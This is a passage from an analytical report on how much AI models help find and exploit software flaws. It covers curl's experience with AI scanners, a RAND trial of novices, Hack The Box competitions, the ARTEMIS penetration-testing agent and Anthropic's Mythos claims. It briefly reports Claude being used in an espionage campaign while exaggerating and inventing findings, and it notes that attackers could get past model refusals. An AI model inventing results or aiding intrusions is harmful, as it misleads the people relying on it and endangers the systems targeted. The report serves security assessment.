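| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that were not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

Curl's team rated all 12 confirmed vulnerabilities as low severity.

Stenberg concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. But those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months, so many of the easier mistakes were gone before Mythos searched the code. Mythos also found about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

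On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, showed an empty list. AISLE then sent its 29 reports, and Fort, who works there, announced a score of "six to zero". The comparison is more credible because the rivals' empty lists were public before AISLE's results. However, curl's developers had already fixed flaws those tools had found in earlier scans, so the zeros do not measure everything the tools could find. Fort also doesn't say what the scan cost or how much of the work AISLE's staff did.

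The most serious flaw of the year was found outside these three scans. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a vulnerability that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) says Tong found it with OSS-Scanner, which "presumably" involved Anthropic's AI models. The cause was a use-after-free, meaning curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. Curl's team rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only two others since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. In *curl 8.23.0*, Stenberg (2026) announced the fix on October 14, along with fixes for 23 other vulnerabilities.

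This discovery was much more important than the 12 in the table, but it still doesn't give attackers an easy way to break into people's computers. An attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and an arrangement of memory that varies from system to system. Stenberg estimates that an attack has a slim chance of success and would most likely cause a crash. Tong's report included a complete set-up for reproducing the problem, but Stenberg doesn't say how much of it a model produced.

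The discovery persuaded curl to join OSS-Scanner. In November, 41 of the service's 45 claims identified a real problem, but only five were vulnerabilities, a confirmation rate of 11%. That was below the 2026 average, although curl had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. In the worst case, the tool's proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

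Stenberg's doubts about Mythos do not extend to AI in general. In the same post, he wrote that all modern models are good at finding security flaws and that "Anyone with time and some experimental spirits can find security problems now." If he is right, keeping one model from the public does little to stop attackers from finding flaws. But as a maintainer, he sees the reports and not how people produced them. Rogers, Fort and Tong are all specialists, so their successes do not show what a novice could do.

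### What attackers did with the flaws

Stenberg warned in April that attackers could find the same problems with the same tools before projects had time to fix them. The evidence that attackers could do this is stronger than the evidence that they have.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that public records for the year listed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has roughly doubled, as 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If all the additional flaws had been useless to attackers, the share would have roughly halved. The figures don't show who found the exploited flaws or whether the attackers used AI.

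Flaws found by AI are being fixed slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of these flaws. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. The list may lag behind the repairs.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes intrusions that depended little on finding new flaws in widely used software. Anthropic believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with existing open-source tools. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results. Claude probably saved the group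 a great deal of labour, which would be offensive uplift, but Anthropic could not measure what the group would have achieved without it.

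## Experiments with novices, experts and agents

A randomised trial provides the comparison that Anthropic lacked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the trial from RAND, and Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026.

### A trial with 157 people

Half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools. Some participants were novices and others were "technical". The technical group included people with some background in cybersecurity but no expert attackers, because RAND wanted to know how much AI helps the less skilled. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the trial, reports that participants used the models as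 chatbots and had eight hours.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each a series of questions that led to a complete attack. The trial therefore measured offensive uplift in general, and vulnerability discovery was only part of it.

Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

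That does not show that AI gave no help. Suppose each group had 39 novices (about a quarter of 157), and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. These numbers are invented, but they give the same 18-point gain. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39 points, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it subtracts one imprecise gain from another. If the technical groups were the same size as the novice groups, the 13-point difference between the gains of 18 and 5 points would have an interval of roughly −17 to +43. RAND describes its evidence for skill-levelling as limited, which seems right. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain, since more of them would presumably have finished it anyway. The harder chains could provide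 little evidence about uplift of any size because hardly anyone in either group completed them.

Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them throughout the attack. Schachner (2026) reports a similar effect in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, using a case study of novice learning. An AI agent made capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises easier to start by providing an overview, structure and guidance. A case study like this can describe how AI helps beginners, but it can't measure how much more they achieve with it.

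RAND also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were also statistically insignificant. Although access to AI was randomly assigned, the comparisons include only people who finished, so the finishers with and without AI may differ in other ways.

This can bias the result in either direction. Suppose 10 able novices would finish in four hours each without AI. With AI they take two hours, but eight slower novices now also finish, in six hours each. The average falls only from four hours to 3.8, even though AI halved the time of everyone who would have finished anyway. The opposite happens if 10 fast people finish in three hours and five slow ones in seven, and AI saves no time but its refusals make the slow ones give up. The average then falls from 4.3 hours to three, and AI appears to make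 people 1.4 times faster. Since AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest chain, the bias there may well have hidden some of the time saved.

In the real trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND says this made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured how much models helped people with safeguards on, and an attacker who could get around the safeguards might have gained more.

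### The same challenges with an agent

The trial's results went out of date quickly. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with hung processes.

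This is some of the best evidence for the view that AI replaces skill. In the trial, almost all the technical participants failed the harder chains despite having eight hours and a chatbot. Claude Code succeeded with an operator who contributed almost nothing, so an operator's security training no longer seemed to matter for these tasks.

But RAND's team ran the agent themselves in the retest, and they did not compare novices who had the agent with novices who didn't. A real novice might fail to install the software, give up when a process hangs, or not know what to ask for. The biology novices that Zhang and colleagues studied scored only about half as high on one test as the models did alone. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help them install it.

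RAND's retest also used newer models and replaced chatbots with agents, which can run commands themselves instead of relying on a user to carry out their suggestions. The results therefore can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so not every solution started from an untouched system. RAND treats this as a danger in its own right, because an agent might exploit what an earlier intruder left behind.

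The larger limitation is that these were CTF exercises. Each was certain to contain a way in, and nobody was watching for intruders. In a real company, staff might notice the attack and stop it, perhaps with AI's help. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with active defenders, but they still conclude that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is plausible for known flaws that nobody has fixed, but it is a much weaker claim than saying novices can find new flaws in well-maintained software.

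AISI has since tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that has stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division, starting without any login details for them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

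The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So by December 2026, agents no longer needed a planted flaw to succeed, but nobody had shown that they could beat active defenders. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Zorz notes that a person steering the agent could improve its results, in which case expertise would still have some value.

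### Hack The Box's two answers

RAND's trial did not include experts. The best-known comparison that does include them comes from a 72-hour competition that Hack The Box, a security training company, ran in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. Eighty-seven of the AI teams (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the human-only teams (46%).

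People disagree about whether strong or weak teams gained more from AI because the company used two measures that give opposite answers:

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

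Better teams show a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger one in speed. Neither column supports Mitchell's headline claim that AI "hinders rookies", though Hack The Box gives no separate figures for the lowest-ranked teams.

Both trends are less informative than they look, because the company sorted teams by how they ranked in the competition itself. A team of beginners with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5% and count as elite. If all the teams were in one ranking, the sorting would also make the solve rates more similar, since teams with similar ranks usually solve similar numbers of challenges. If each group had its own ranking, the top 5% of AI teams included only six teams.

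Also, a group that already solves 60% of the challenges can improve by at most a factor of 1.67, however much AI helps. The speeds cover only teams that solved a given challenge, so they have the same selection problem as RAND's.

The figure of 3.2 also depends on an unusual way of averaging, and other calculations give smaller ratios that still favour AI. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, and then averaged these ratios. A challenge that almost no human-only team solved can therefore have a large effect. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that tried and solved nothing lowers these rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

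The AI teams' advantage also varied with the difficulty of the challenges. On the "very easy" ones, AI teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a smaller gap of 14.2 points but a larger ratio. The ratio peaked at 3.89 on medium challenges and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Three of the 36 challenges were not solved by any AI team.

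A more basic problem is that teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the competition was not the "controlled comparison" that Hack The Box calls it. The teams that brought agents may have been more skilled, more motivated or better funded. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, which suggests that many were beginners or not trying very hard.

A later competition shows how strongly AI use can correlate with skill. In 2026, only 54 teams registered agent accounts, but 17 of them finished in the top 25. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the success. Agent accounts earned 4.6% of all points. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who brought agents were those who needed help least. If the same was true in November 2025, some of the AI teams'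 advantage came from their human members.

Pogorelec's title refers to the November result, in which the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This is weak evidence that the best human-only teams can outperform the best AI teams, because there were eight times as many human-only teams and so many more chances for one to be exceptional.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

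Hack The Box used artificial challenges. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about 10 hours looking for vulnerabilities and ran several AI agents on the same network.

One of these was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built. Its supervising model sends other models to investigate several targets at once, and a separate component checks whether their findings are relevant and reproducible. The researchers scored its first 10 hours of work. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical complexity, with more credit for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming that it existed.

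The better of two versions combined models from several companies. It submitted 11 findings, of which nine (82%) were valid, and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other version ran on GPT-5 and also submitted 11 findings, but only 55% were valid, and it beat five of the professionals.

The ranking depends partly on the scoring. One professional had 13 valid findings and a higher severity score than ARTEMIS but finished fourth because the findings were less complex. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, so ARTEMIS's 82% valid rate is good for an AI agent but low by their standard. In one false report, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

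The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the paper's abstract gives for a professional. The abstract also cites $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but that was the cost of the GPT-5 version, not the one that came second.

Like XBOW's benchmark, this study compares AI with people and does not measure uplift, since none of the professionals worked with ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS's second place does not show whether a professional using it would find far more vulnerabilities or whether the two would mostly find the same ones.

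Some details suggest that the professionals and ARTEMIS would find more together. Eight professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool. ARTEMIS missed it, partly because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional missed because modern browsers wouldn't load its login page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble spotting a promising pattern than exploiting one. An expert could presumably help by showing it where to look, but nobody tested this.

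The researchers' expertise also mattered. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, but only two when run in the coding agent Codex. The study was small, with only one scored run of each agent version. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious activity they would normally have blocked, which helped both the professionals and the agents. The results are a reasonable guide to how well agents could find flaws in late 2025, but not to how often a real intruder would avoid being stopped.

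### Working exploits by morning

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in April, bears more directly on novices and real software. It reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The engineers left it running overnight and woke to "a complete, working exploit".

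This is an anecdote from the model's developer. In the post, Anthropic doesn't report how many engineers tried, how many failed, or which software they targeted, and it doesn't compare them with engineers who lacked the model. Its engineers are also unusual novices. They presumably understand software well, they use AI all day, and they had a model that the company was withholding from the public. Anthropic also had an interest in presenting its new model as a breakthrough, although that claim invited scrutiny of the model's safety.

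The story is still plausible, because the model needed little direction in Anthropic's searches. The researchers gave it a program's source code and a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Carlini and colleagues report that, without further human help, the model found almost all of the vulnerabilities they identified. If that prompt is enough, a security expert has little to add at this stage. Experts still checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them to maintainers, but an attacker could skip that step.

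The post also gives a reason for caution about RAND's retest. Opus 4.6, one of the two models RAND used, had a success rate near zero when Anthropic tested whether it could develop exploits by itself. In one test, it turned vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the test. RAND's challenges must therefore have been much easier than attacking a modern browser, and a novice with Claude Code in April 2026 could probably solve them but not exploit a modern browser.

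Even Mythos Preview sometimes failed. It found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, and it could not write a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that runs virtual machines. Its search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The most critical flaw it found there let an attacker crash a machine, but not take it over. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so an engineer who leaves the model running for one night may need some luck to get a similar result.
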